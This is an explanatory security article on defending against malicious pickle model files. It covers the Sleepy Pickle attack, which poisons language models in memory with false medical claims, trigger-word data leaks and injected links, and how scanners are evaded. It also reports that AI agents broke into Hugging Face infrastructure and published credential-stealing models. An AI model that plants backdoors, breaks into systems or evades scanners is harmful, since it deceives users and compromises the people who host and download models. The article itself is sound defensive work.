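# Boyan Milanov's recommended defenses against malicious machine-learning model files

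## What Milanov advised and the danger it answers

Developers share many machine-learning models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Anyone who can add instructions to the file can therefore run code on any computer that loads it. Security researchers have known this for years, but the format is still widely used, which leaves people who download models to decide how to protect themselves.

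Boyan Milanov addressed that problem in three posts for the security firm Trail of Bits, two in June 2024 and one in September 2025. He introduced an attack called Sleepy Pickle in the first post. He was a senior security engineer at the firm and now works at the AI Now Institute, where he and Heidy Khlaaf wrote the technical part of *Double Agents* (2026), on an attack that turns defensive AI agents against their users.

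### How loading a pickle file runs code

Loading a pickle file can run code because of how the format handles functions and classes. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle*, the format records only the name of a function or class and where Python can find it, not the code itself. To rebuild a saved object, the loader has to find the function or class on the user's own machine, fetch it and, in many cases, call it. An instruction that fetches something in this way is an import. By default, the loader will fetch any function or class that the file names, including functions that have nothing to do with machine learning.

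Trail of Bits gave a harmless example in *Never a dill moment* (2021), the post in which it released Fickling, its open-source tool for decompiling, analysing and rewriting pickle files. The firm's researchers saved a short Python list as a pickle file, then used Fickling to add instructions to it. These call a built-in Python function that runs text as code, and give it a line that prints "Hello World!" When Python loads the file, it prints the greeting and then returns the original list unchanged. If the added code had produced no visible output, the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

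Pickle's own instructions have no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but the format is still dangerous because they can import and call Python code, which has no such limits. Trail of Bits added that the import alone can be enough, since Python runs a module's code when it imports the module. The official documentation therefore tells users never to load pickle data that comes from an untrusted source or that someone could have tampered with on the way.

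### Sleepy Pickle and the limits of a sandbox

The obvious target for such an attack is the computer that loads the file, but Milanov concedes in part 1 of *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* that attacking it is harder than it sounds, because the code runs in an environment the attacker has never seen. Crashing something is fairly easy, but a sandbox (an isolated space that limits the harm a program can do), restricted privileges, a firewall or controls on outgoing traffic can keep the code from damaging the system or stealing data. Sleepy Pickle avoids these obstacles by altering the model instead of attacking the computer.

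The attacker adds code to a pickle file that holds a sound model. When the victim loads the file, the loader rebuilds the model in memory, and the added code changes it there. The code can overwrite some of the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. It can also replace the functions through which the model receives input and returns output. The weights on disk stay the same, so comparing them with a clean copy would reveal nothing wrong. The file as a whole does differ from the original, and a user with a reliable fingerprint of the original would notice. The code can also check the date or time zone before it acts, so a test run at another time or place may show a healthy model.

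Milanov's team tried this on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They prepared a small edit to the weights that made the model claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. They then added code to the model's pickle file that applied the edit when the file was loaded. Because the edit changes so few weights, the addition can be less than 0.1% of the file's size. This was a proof of concept, and Milanov gives no figure for how often the altered model repeated the claim. In a second demonstration, the altered model recorded what users gave it to read and released the record to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word. In a third, it inserted malicious links into summaries of web pages.

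A sandbox doesn't help in these cases. It restricts what a program can do to the machine around it, and a firewall restricts which connections the program can make, but neither checks whether a medical answer is true. Both the false answer and the documents stolen in the second demonstration leave the sandbox through the application's normal output, which has to stay open. Milanov says firewalls and data-loss tools don't help here because everything happens inside the model's own code and through the application's public interface. An organisation that runs an untrusted pickle file in a well-built sandbox has protected its servers but may still be serving a poisoned model to its customers.

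Milanov described a variant called Sticky Pickle in part 2 of *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*. It copies itself into later versions of the model when a user modifies and saves it. It also disguises its code to get past scanners, which are programs that check whether a model file looks dangerous.

### The recommendations in order

At the end of Part 1, Milanov says the best protection is to use only models from trusted organisations and rely on safer file formats such as safetensors. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions to run. The format comes from Hugging Face, the company behind the largest model hub, a website where people publish and download trained models. Milanov then rules out two alternatives: scanning and the restricted unpickler, a replacement for Python's pickle loader that blocks imports its policy does not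 permit. He calls both "ineffective defenses that dedicated attackers can circumvent in practice".

Part 2, also from June 2024, begins its advice with a concession: the major machine-learning frameworks will need a long time to move away from pickle. For the meantime Milanov lists three steps:

1. Do not use pickle files to distribute models.
2. Adopt safer alternatives such as safetensors.
3. If pickle is unavoidable, scan the files with Fickling.

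In September 2025, Milanov returned to the people covered by the third step. His post *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* announced that Fickling could now enforce an allowlist of imports judged safe and block all others while a file loads. He judged the existing scanners on Hugging Face too easy to evade, having slipped a malicious test file past them. He still ended the post by reminding readers that the best way to avoid pickle attacks is to avoid pickle entirely.

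The only recommendation Milanov makes in all three posts is to replace pickle with a format such as safetensors. His advice about trusted organisations appears in part 1 but is not among part 2's three steps or in the 2025 post. Much of the rest was already common advice. Trail of Bits had called avoiding pickle the ideal solution in 2021, before Milanov's posts, and Hugging Face tells users to know the contributor, keep pickle files out of production and use safetensors. Milanov's own contribution was mostly the attack, which gave people who felt safe using a sandbox a reason to follow the advice, and later the allowlist.

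Milanov's three posts are not entirely consistent. In part 1 he calls scanning ineffective against dedicated attackers, but in part 2, published the same month, he recommends a scanner. He also dismisses restricted unpicklers in part 1, but the tool he presented in 2025 is a restricted unpickler. It takes over from Python's loader and raises an error at any import not on its list of allowed imports.

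This is partly because Milanov recommends Fickling only as a fallback for people who cannot use a better option, and a defense that a determined attacker can defeat may still stop a careless one. In 2025 he also adds an argument that he did not make in 2024. The scanners he criticises use a denylist of imports known to be dangerous, so they let through any dangerous import missing from the list. An allowlist instead errs by blocking harmless files. That difference is real, but it does not justify the sentence in part 1 that condemns all restricted unpicklers, because the standard example in Python's own documentation already uses a short list of permitted names. Either the 2024 verdict was too sweeping or the 2025 tool is weaker than Milanov presents it, and he does not return to the earlier sentence to say which.

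The firm's description of the tool has changed too. In 2021, when Fickling found nothing wrong with a file, it printed a warning that the file might still be unsafe and that users should not load it if it came from an untrusted source. Trail of Bits' current catalogue entry for *Fickling* recommends it for "scanning untrusted model files before you load them". A user who reads only the catalogue could easily take a clean result to mean that the file is safe to load, which the old warning was meant to prevent.

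### How far trust in the source goes

"Only use models from trusted organizations" seems the simplest of Milanov's recommendations, and it works well against impersonation, a common kind of attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 a repository on Hugging Face impersonated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released in April. The fake repository copied the original description word for word, reached the site's trending list and delivered a program that steals information from Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access to it. A user who insisted on OpenAI's own account would have avoided it without knowing how to recognise malicious code. The rule does require users to check the account name rather than rely on the page's description or popularity, both of which were misleading here.

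The two halves of the advice in part 1 support each other, because trust in the publisher covers a risk that a safe format cannot. A file without instructions can still hold a model that its makers trained to misbehave, and the user then has little to judge it by except the makers' reputation.

The rule alone leaves several gaps. An attacker who takes over a trusted organisation's account can upload a malicious file under its name. Hugging Face advises its users to turn on multi-factor authentication and pay attention to signed commits, which are uploads that carry a cryptographic signature. A signature helps if the attacker doesn't have the signing key and the person downloading the file checks the signature. Even then, it guarantees where the file came from but not that the file is safe, as the company explains on its *Pickle Scanning* page.

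An attacker who intercepts the download doesn't need to compromise the publisher's account, because they can replace the clean file before it reaches the user. In part 1, Milanov lists interception first among the delivery routes, followed by others that include phishing, insiders and compromise of the supply chain (the people and systems a file passes through on its way to the user). Python's documentation suggests signing pickle data so that the recipient can detect tampering, but in 2021 Trail of Bits knew of no machine-learning file format that included a checksum of the model. It also found that libraries able to verify downloads, such as TensorFlow, left the check off by default.

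Milanov himself identifies the gap that matters most for Sleepy Pickle, which is that the malicious file need not be a model. Any pickle file that a program loads alongside a model can alter that model in memory, so an attacker needs to control only one pickle file anywhere in an organisation's supply chain. A company could get every model from a trustworthy source and still be compromised by another kind of file that nobody thought to vet. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover every pickle file in the system, and giving up the format then looks like less work. Sticky Pickle makes matters worse, because an honest organisation that adapts an infected model and publishes the result would pass the infection on under its own good name.

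The host of the files has to be trustworthy as well. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the incident shows that a user who trusts a publisher on a hub also relies on the hub's security.

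In January 2021, Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They replied that users were responsible for judging where a model came from and whether to trust it. Trail of Bits called this insufficient, citing lookalike package names and how easily malicious code can be slipped into a legitimate model. Milanov also leaves trust to the user, but his advice is more defensible because he pairs it with a safer format. He does not explain how to judge whether an organisation is trustworthy.

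In Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*, Nate Nelson repeats the recommendation of safetensors and quotes Trail of Bits on the value of sandboxes. The article's new suggestions all come from David Brauchler, a consultant at the security firm NCC Group. Brauchler says organisations set on using a pickled model could load it in a sandbox and convert it there to safetensors. This protects the machine but may not stop Sleepy Pickle. If the conversion uses Python's ordinary loader, the hidden code runs inside the sandbox, and any change it makes to the weights can end up in the new, supposedly safe file.

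Brauchler calls the conversion a "Band-Aid" in any case, because users cannot tell from a clean format whether the model's makers built in a backdoor. Brauchler prefers to keep the data a model retrieves strictly separate from the code it uses, and to design the surrounding system so that a misbehaving model cannot hurt the application's users or the organisation's assets. That goes further than anything in Milanov's three posts and is much more work than changing a file format.

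## Replacing pickle with safetensors

Safetensors removes the need to judge whether a file's instructions are dangerous, because the format has none. A scanner has to recognise an attack, and a restricted unpickler needs a sound list of what to permit, but a safetensors reader only copies numbers into memory. An attacker can put any numbers into the file, but loading them doesn't fetch or call a Python function.

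Safetensors also makes tampering easier to find. Sleepy Pickle left the weights on disk untouched, but any altered weight in a safetensors file is stored on disk, so someone with the original file can find it by comparing the two.

### What the file contains

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library that reads and writes the format. The first eight bytes store the header's length as a whole number. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and gives each array's name, number type, shape and two offsets that mark where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

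Take a model with a single array, "w", made up of two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its header could be:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

The array holds 2 × 3 = 6 numbers of 4 bytes (32 bits) each, so the data takes 6 × 4 = 24 bytes. Offsets are measured from the start of the data, not the file, so they run from 0 to 24. This header is 57 bytes long, so the whole file is 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes. If the offsets spanned 20 or 28 bytes, the library would reject the file because they would not match the shape. A second array would have to begin at 24, because the rules forbid gaps and overlaps.

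The library also rejects headers above 100 MB, so that a malicious file cannot tie up a computer with an enormous block of JSON. The header's optional metadata section can hold only plain text. The library has about 400 lines of code, according to its documentation, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that TensorFlow users often chose. The documentation calls this comparison "probably biased", but a smaller program leaves fewer places for mistakes.

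### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with Hugging Face and Stability AI to commission Trail of Bits to look for such mistakes. Two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. Milanov was not a named author.

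The firm reviewed the fixes on 26 April and judged nine of the ten findings resolved. The remaining finding concerned empty arrays, which Hugging Face had banned as the auditors suggested. Hugging Face then reversed the change because PyTorch produces such arrays and the ban would have blocked legitimate models.

In their summary, the auditors highlighted that an attacker could create polyglots, which are files valid in two formats at once. The library checked that there were no gaps between the arrays, but not that the data ended with the last array. An attacker could therefore append a second file in a format such as ZIP, which still opens normally when other data comes first. One program might then load a harmless model from the file while another loaded a backdoored model in the format of Keras, a different machine-learning framework. The auditors built working examples with four formats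 and made their report a polyglot that opens as both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

Hugging Face fixed this by making the library reject any file with extra data at the end. The auditors also wanted every file to have a version number and to start with a fixed signature, which would make polyglots harder to build. The current description of the format includes neither.

Another finding concerned headers that list the same array name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects them, but other parsers may keep the first or last entry, so two programs could load different models from the same file. The documentation now bans duplicate names but warns that some parsers may not enforce the ban.

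The safety of a safetensors file depends partly on which program reads it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that a header with enormous dimensions could make the size calculation overflow, so that a result too large for the computer to store wraps round to a small, plausible number. Hugging Face's library only crashed, because it uses Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Hugging Face then added a check. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* reports that a separate reader in C++ lacked that check, so a malicious file could corrupt the memory of a program that relied on it. Attackers can sometimes use such memory errors to run code, even though the format has no instructions.

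EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported no critical flaw leading to code execution in the library. That fairly summarizes the audit's results for the library, and the post acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Two consultants spent a week on the audit, which is short, though the program is small. The post's list of important findings omits the one about the script for converting pickle files, which matters most to people who have old ones.

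### Converting an existing pickle file

Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually means loading it first, as with the conversion Brauchler suggested, and loading the file can run any malicious code in it. The auditors found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files without restricting what they could import. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether the script was running on Hugging Face's own servers. The fix was a warning and a request for confirmation.

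The script was running there as part of a public service that converts models on request. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model submitted to the service could run code on it. The warning didn't help because it appeared only when someone ran the script by hand.

The service uses an official bot account to propose each converted file to the model's owner, who can accept or ignore it. HiddenLayer, a security firm, concluded that an attacker could steal the bot's credentials and use its trusted name to propose malicious changes to any repository. HiddenLayer's researchers also showed, in a replica of the service, that an attacker's changes could persist between users, letting the attacker tamper with other people's models submitted for conversion. The researchers did not take the credentials and reported no altered model.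 But the bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and HiddenLayer questioned whether someone had already compromised the service.

By March 2026, Hugging Face had changed the script to use PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, which allows little beyond what is needed to rebuild arrays of numbers. After conversion, the script compares every array with the one it loaded and stops if they differ. This catches conversion errors, but not weights that someone altered before conversion. The script still warns that unpickling is unsafe and suggests that users who don't trust a file use the hosted service instead.

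Milanov's posts don't discuss conversion, but the evidence suggests that a model's publisher is the best person to convert it, because the publisher can save it again from the original without loading a stranger's file. A user should look for the publisher's own safetensors version first. If there is none, the user can convert the file with an up-to-date PyTorch and leave weights-only loading switched on. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* says that setting has been the default since version 2.6. If PyTorch refuses the file, switching this protection off brings back the risk of running malicious code.

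*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a memory flaw in PyTorch that also bypassed weights-only loading. This is a good reason to convert files on an isolated machine with no passwords, access keys or network connection, and to wipe it afterwards. To check whether the converted weights are sound, the user still needs a trustworthy copy to compare them with, or at least tests of the model's behavior.

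### Harmful weights and the files beside them

The safetensors library doesn't check the values of the weights, and accepts even infinities and not-a-number (NaN) values. An attacker could therefore make Milanov's edit to GPT-2-XL, save the result as safetensors and upload it, and the file would load without warning.

In part 1 of his Trail of Bits posts, Milanov treats uploading a malicious model directly as the cruder attack, because the attacker has to persuade people to download that particular model. Safetensors would have blocked two of his three demonstrations as he built them, because they replaced functions in the model's code, which a file of weights cannot do. For the third, the medical attack, the attacker would have had to publish the altered weights, and comparing them with the original could expose the change.

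Besides the weights, running a model requires code that defines its structure and usually a configuration file that supplies its settings. Safetensors does not make either one safe. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found flaws in three open-source libraries that let an attacker run code through a model's settings. One library was from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university laboratory. Two of the three worked only with safetensors weights. They passed the settings to a tool that could call any Python function named in them, and one could read the settings from the safetensors file's metadata.

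The format worked as intended in these cases, since the metadata was only text until the library acted on it. A user who had followed Milanov's advice about formats would still have been exposed. The firm notified the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries have since received fixes. By December 2025, the firm had found no attacks that used the flaws. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, so similar mistakes may well exist elsewhere.

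Model weights can come with other pickle files. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models. A training checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume, includes a small file that records the state of the random-number generator. With older versions of PyTorch, a malicious version of that file could run code. Milanov identified this gap in the rule about trusted organisations, and converting the weights to safetensors closes it only if the other pickle files are also removed.

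### Whether people switch

Many people have not replaced pickle with safetensors, Milanov's first choice. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) measured file formats at ten points over about two years in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files and 21% offered models only as pickle. Repositories with pickle files drew more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the figure was rising.

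That total overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which Transformers already preferred in 2023 if the safetensors library was installed. The remaining 400 million or so are a more serious problem because users had no safetensors version to choose. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Milanov advises people to use models from trusted organisations and to avoid pickle, but for these models they cannot do both without converting the files themselves.

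More recent figures show that pickle is still widely used. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in two quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. These are counts of files, not models. Transformers automatically saves training settings as a pickle file, so some of the 1.3 million may be small files that accompany safetensors weights, though they are still unsafe to load from a stranger.

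In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors came out in September 2022 and were still active in 2024. In 95.7% of the 418 updates that added safetensors files, maintainers accepted a proposal from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files. This helps people with older software, but programs can still load the unsafe version.

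Most owners did not respond to the tool. Across some 35,000 repositories, 83.5% of its proposals were still open and only 13.9% had led to a change. This does not mean owners rejected safetensors, because anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, and owners are told in the tool's standard message to "feel free to ignore" it. Acceptance also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

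Some owners had practical reasons to hesitate. In the discussions that Casey and colleagues read, developers complained that converted files failed to load and that models performed worse after conversion. The researchers worry that the format itself may damage models, but their evidence is these complaints, which faults in the conversion tool could also explain. The tool's comparison of arrays should catch altered numbers, but not every problem in the code that uses them.

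Pickle is also more convenient than safetensors because it can save a whole model, including custom parts, as one Python object. With safetensors, the developer has to supply the model's code separately. Ohayon and colleagues expect pickle to remain widely used for this reason, and because so many existing libraries depend on it. Safetensors has the advantage of speed. Hugging Face reports that it cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. One developer in the study by Casey and colleagues said the point of using safetensors was faster loading, rather than security.

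Software defaults may persuade more people than either argument. Version 5 of Transformers removed the option to save models as pickle, which alm0stsurely discovered while repairing a tool that still used the old setting (*The Breaking Change*, 2026). In April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face hub and says the format has not changed. Version 0.8.0 of safetensors followed with faster loading on Apple computers and support for more hardware, according to the release notes in *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (GitHub, 2026).

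According to the same announcement, the safetensors and PyTorch teams are working towards using the format within PyTorch. PyTorch matters most among the frameworks that Milanov expected to be slow to leave pickle, because many pickle files come from its ordinary save function. If that function wrote safetensors by default, developers who never think about file formats would stop creating more pickle files.

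## What scanning on model hubs catches and misses

Until PyTorch saves models as safetensors by default, people will keep uploading pickle files to Hugging Face, and the site will keep scanning them for malicious code. Milanov considers those scans too easy to evade. The evidence supports him on determined attackers, though such scanners can catch most of the malicious files researchers have collected.

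### How Hugging Face checks an upload

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program, on every file in a repository whenever someone uploads a change, according to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*. It also checks pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source tool that looks for dangerous imports. The security firm JFrog (2025) credits PickleScan to Hugging Face and Microsoft.

PickleScan reads a pickle file without loading it. It goes through the instructions in order, lists every function or class the file would import, and compares those names with a denylist. For example, a file that imports Python's function for running text as code triggers a warning. The scanner does not track how the file uses the import, so it cannot distinguish a harmless use of a risky function from an attack.

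Hugging Face added Protect AI's scanner in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, and JFrog's in March 2025. In October 2025 the site began showing results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that gathers verdicts from many security tools. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced in August 2025 that the program could now detect pickle attacks in common model files, so Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning is out of date in still warning that ClamAV does not cover them.

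Visitors see the scan results next to the files. For example, Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* carries the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe", and the file's entry lists the import the scanner detected.

Hugging Face labels unsafe files but does not automatically block them. Its documentation describes a warning to visitors and a recommendation that the repository's owner remove the file, but does not mention stopping downloads. Checkmarx wrote in 2024 that users could still download and load flagged files. Hugging Face does take down malicious repositories once it learns of them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories in one day in November 2026 after an AI agent had published models that steal passwords and keys, one of which had carried no warning.

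*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that when the scanners disagree, the site shows the most severe verdict. One scanner can therefore catch what another misses, but a single false alarm also overrides the other verdicts. The study also found that the site labeled two malicious test models "Safe" although none of the scanners supported their format, Skops. A missing label doesn't show that a model is safe either, because the scan may be pending or may have failed.

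Malicious models in formats other than pickle can stay online too. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, and together they had 2,428 downloads. Two hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Hugging Face then disabled all five, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

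### Milanov's case against denylists

In his September 2025 post for Trail of Bits, Milanov describes the site's warning as "a little tag" and argues that the denylist method behind it is inherently limited. An effective denylist would have to name every dangerous import in virtually every Python library, which he calls impossible in practice. Libraries also change, so even a complete list would soon be out of date.

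Hugging Face says on its pickle scanning page that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. The company does not actively audit Python packages, and it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. It also suggests an allowlist as a possible improvement, an approach Milanov's team later took with Fickling.

Milanov's team uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners did not flag it. The file used a dangerous import that lets an attacker replace the original model with one loaded from the internet. As with Sleepy Pickle, the attacker could control the model's answers without harming the victim's computer.

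The test covered only one file, and Milanov withheld the name of the import. That was responsible, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the test or checking whether the scanners now detect the file. The test shows that evasion was possible in September 2025, but not how often it would work.

Other researchers have also found malicious public models that scanning missed. Six months before Milanov's post, JFrog described a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe even though it fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. ReversingLabs, another security firm, found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the firm's researcher makes much the same complaint as Milanov, that denylists cannot adapt as threats change.

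### The PickleBall comparison

Kellas and colleagues measured both how many popular models still use pickle and how often scanners fail. They tested four tools on 252 harmless models, made with 16 software libraries, and 84 malicious files.

Two of the tools were scanners. ModelScan checks a file's imports against a denylist without running the file, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does to the computer. The other two tools, PyTorch's weights-only unpickler and PickleBall, were restricted unpicklers. PickleBall, which the researchers built, analyses a library's source code to work out which imports that library's models need, and blocks all others.

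| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | Restricted unpickler | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted unpickler | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

One sentence in the paper says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but the table of results and another sentence both give 16.

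Five of the nine files that got past ModelScan used imports missing from its denylist. Three more brought in further malicious content only as they loaded, which ModelScan could not detect because it does not run files. The malicious part of the ninth came after the point where ModelScan stopped reading. Python's loader would stop there too, so that file is harmless unless another malicious file loads the rest of it.

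ModelTracer flags a file that starts a program, opens a network connection or changes file permissions, but not one that only reads or writes files. Kellas and colleagues blame ModelTracer's 40 misses on its short list of suspicious actions.

The test probably overstates how well scanners detect malicious files. Of the 84 malicious files in the collection, 82 had already been found on Hugging Face by two scanners, so it contains few attacks that every scanner would miss. The researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Later work has not solved this problem. *DITTO* (2026) tests a new scanner on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, but its malicious models come from the PickleBall collection and earlier studies.

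The restricted unpicklers probably refuse fewer models in everyday use than they did here. The weights-only unpickler refused all 95 models from four of the 16 libraries and none from the other 12. The researchers had also looked for libraries that add their own features to PyTorch's standard models, which makes unusual imports more likely. Of the 1,426 popular repositories they checked that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) contained a file that the weights-only unpickler would refuse.

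### False alarms

A scanner's false alarm is less disruptive than an unpickler blocking the file, because the user can still load the model. But the user then has to decide whether to believe the warning.

One of the harmless models that Hugging Face flagged was made with flair, a library for analysing text. The model picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. It needs imports that the weights-only unpickler doesn't allow, so flair turns that protection off, which leaves users dependent on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations by hand and then reading flair's source code, which few users would do.

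JFrog analysed every model that Hugging Face had marked unsafe based on pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog has an interest in a high figure because it sells a competing scanner, which it promotes as a cure for false alarms. Still, the figure is plausible. It does not conflict with ModelScan's much lower false-alarm rate in the PickleBall test, because JFrog counted the share of warnings that were wrong, while Kellas and colleagues counted the share of harmless models that drew a warning.

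Suppose a hub holds 10,000 pickle models, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the PickleBall test, ModelScan would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 634 of the 9,990 harmless models. Nearly 99% of its warnings would be false alarms because harmless models far outnumber malicious ones.

Protect AI's scanner deliberately flags any code that a model can run, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. By April 2025 it had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, though an issue is not necessarily an attack. JFrog argues that people who see so many warnings learn to ignore them, including the ones that matter.

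### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even with a complete denylist, a scanner could still miss malicious files, because it can only check the imports it finds. If the scanner parses a file differently from the program that loads the file, it may overlook an import on its list.

Python comes with three separate programs for reading pickle files, two that load the files and one that only lists their instructions. Applegate and Kellas (2026) report in *PICKLEFUZZER* that every public pickle scanner they know of relies on the one that lists instructions. A file that makes this program fail may therefore escape the scanner and still load normally.

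Applegate and Kellas built a tool that generates random pickle files, gives each one to all three programs and records any disagreement. It found 14 discrepancies in about a week of running, all within the first ten minutes of a run. Four were critical for scanners. The researchers used one of them to make a malicious file that ran commands when loaded but raised no alert in PickleScan's summary. By the time they published their paper in May 2026, Python's developers had released six fixes, which covered three of the four critical discrepancies.

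PickleScan also had flaws. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four from 2025, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more. In five of the seven, PickleScan missed or failed to open something that PyTorch would still load. The other two were weaknesses in how it recognised dangerous imports.

PickleScan's maintainer had fixed the four flaws Sonatype reported by version 0.0.23, and fixed JFrog's three in version 0.0.31, released on 2 September 2025, about nine weeks after JFrog reported them. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now offers version 1.0.4. PickleScan reports failed scans separately from clean results, so users who run it on their own computers should also treat a failed scan as a warning.

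Milanov's argument against denylists does not cover this second weakness. Even a scanner that used an allowlist could miss an import if it misread the file. A restricted unpickler avoids this because it loads the file itself and checks each import as it loads. This is a good reason to check imports at load time, and Milanov could have used it to support the Fickling feature he was announcing.

JFrog instead defends a well-maintained denylist backed by a research team, and warns that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. JFrog sells a product of this kind, but its warning about allowlists is fair, since flair did disable the weights-only unpickler.

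### The case for scanning anyway

Hub scanning is free for users and requires no technical knowledge. It also gives some protection to people using software that loads pickle files without restrictions, such as flair. ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious files (89%) in the PickleBall test. Researchers had most of the 84 files only because scanners had found them on Hugging Face.

In the example of 10,000 models, a model picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If ModelScan finds nothing wrong with it, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,700. That is a useful reduction for a check that takes no effort, as long as the attackers resemble those in the test, who mostly used methods that scanners already recognised.

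PickleScan and ModelScan are free to download, so a careful attacker can test a malicious file against them before uploading it. A clean result from either tool is therefore very weak evidence that a file is safe.

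## Fickling and the allowlist for those who keep pickle

An attacker can also test a malicious file against Fickling, because Trail of Bits publishes it as open-source software. Milanov's team designed the allowlist to leave no gaps that an attacker could find this way.

Fickling has two defenses. Its static analysis inspects a file without running it and rates how dangerous it looks. Its load-time check, announced in 2025, blocks any import not on the allowlist. The two defenses are easy to confuse because a program can run either automatically when it loads a file.

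### From decompiler to load-time check

When Trail of Bits released Fickling in 2021, it was mainly a tool for taking pickle files apart. Fickling follows a file's instructions as Python's loader would, but it writes out the function calls as Python code instead of executing them, so an analyst can read what the file would do without running it. In the "Hello World!" example, the added call appears on its own line above the original list, and Fickling's safety check reports it as almost certain evidence of a malicious file.

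The static analysis searches this decompiled code for dangerous imports and for function calls whose results the file never uses. A legitimate file calls functions to build parts of the saved object, so a call that contributes nothing is suspicious, though it is much weaker evidence than a dangerous import. By March 2024, Fickling gave each file a severity rating with reasons and could open several kinds of PyTorch file, according to Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems*.

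The version of Fickling that Milanov recommended in June 2024 had its own denylist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1372* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, shows that until January 2026 one of Fickling's main checks compared imports with a list of just 12 modules (units of Python code that a program can import). Milanov's 2025 complaint about denylists therefore applied to part of his own firm's tool.

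A developer turns on the load-time check by adding one line at the start of a program. Trail of Bits tells developers to put it before the program imports PyTorch or any other library that uses pickle. The check doesn't decompile the model file or assign it a severity rating.

### Milanov's four criteria

Pickle's own instructions can do little harm without imports, so the protection depends on which imports the list permits. In his September 2025 post for Trail of Bits, Milanov sets four conditions for a safe import:

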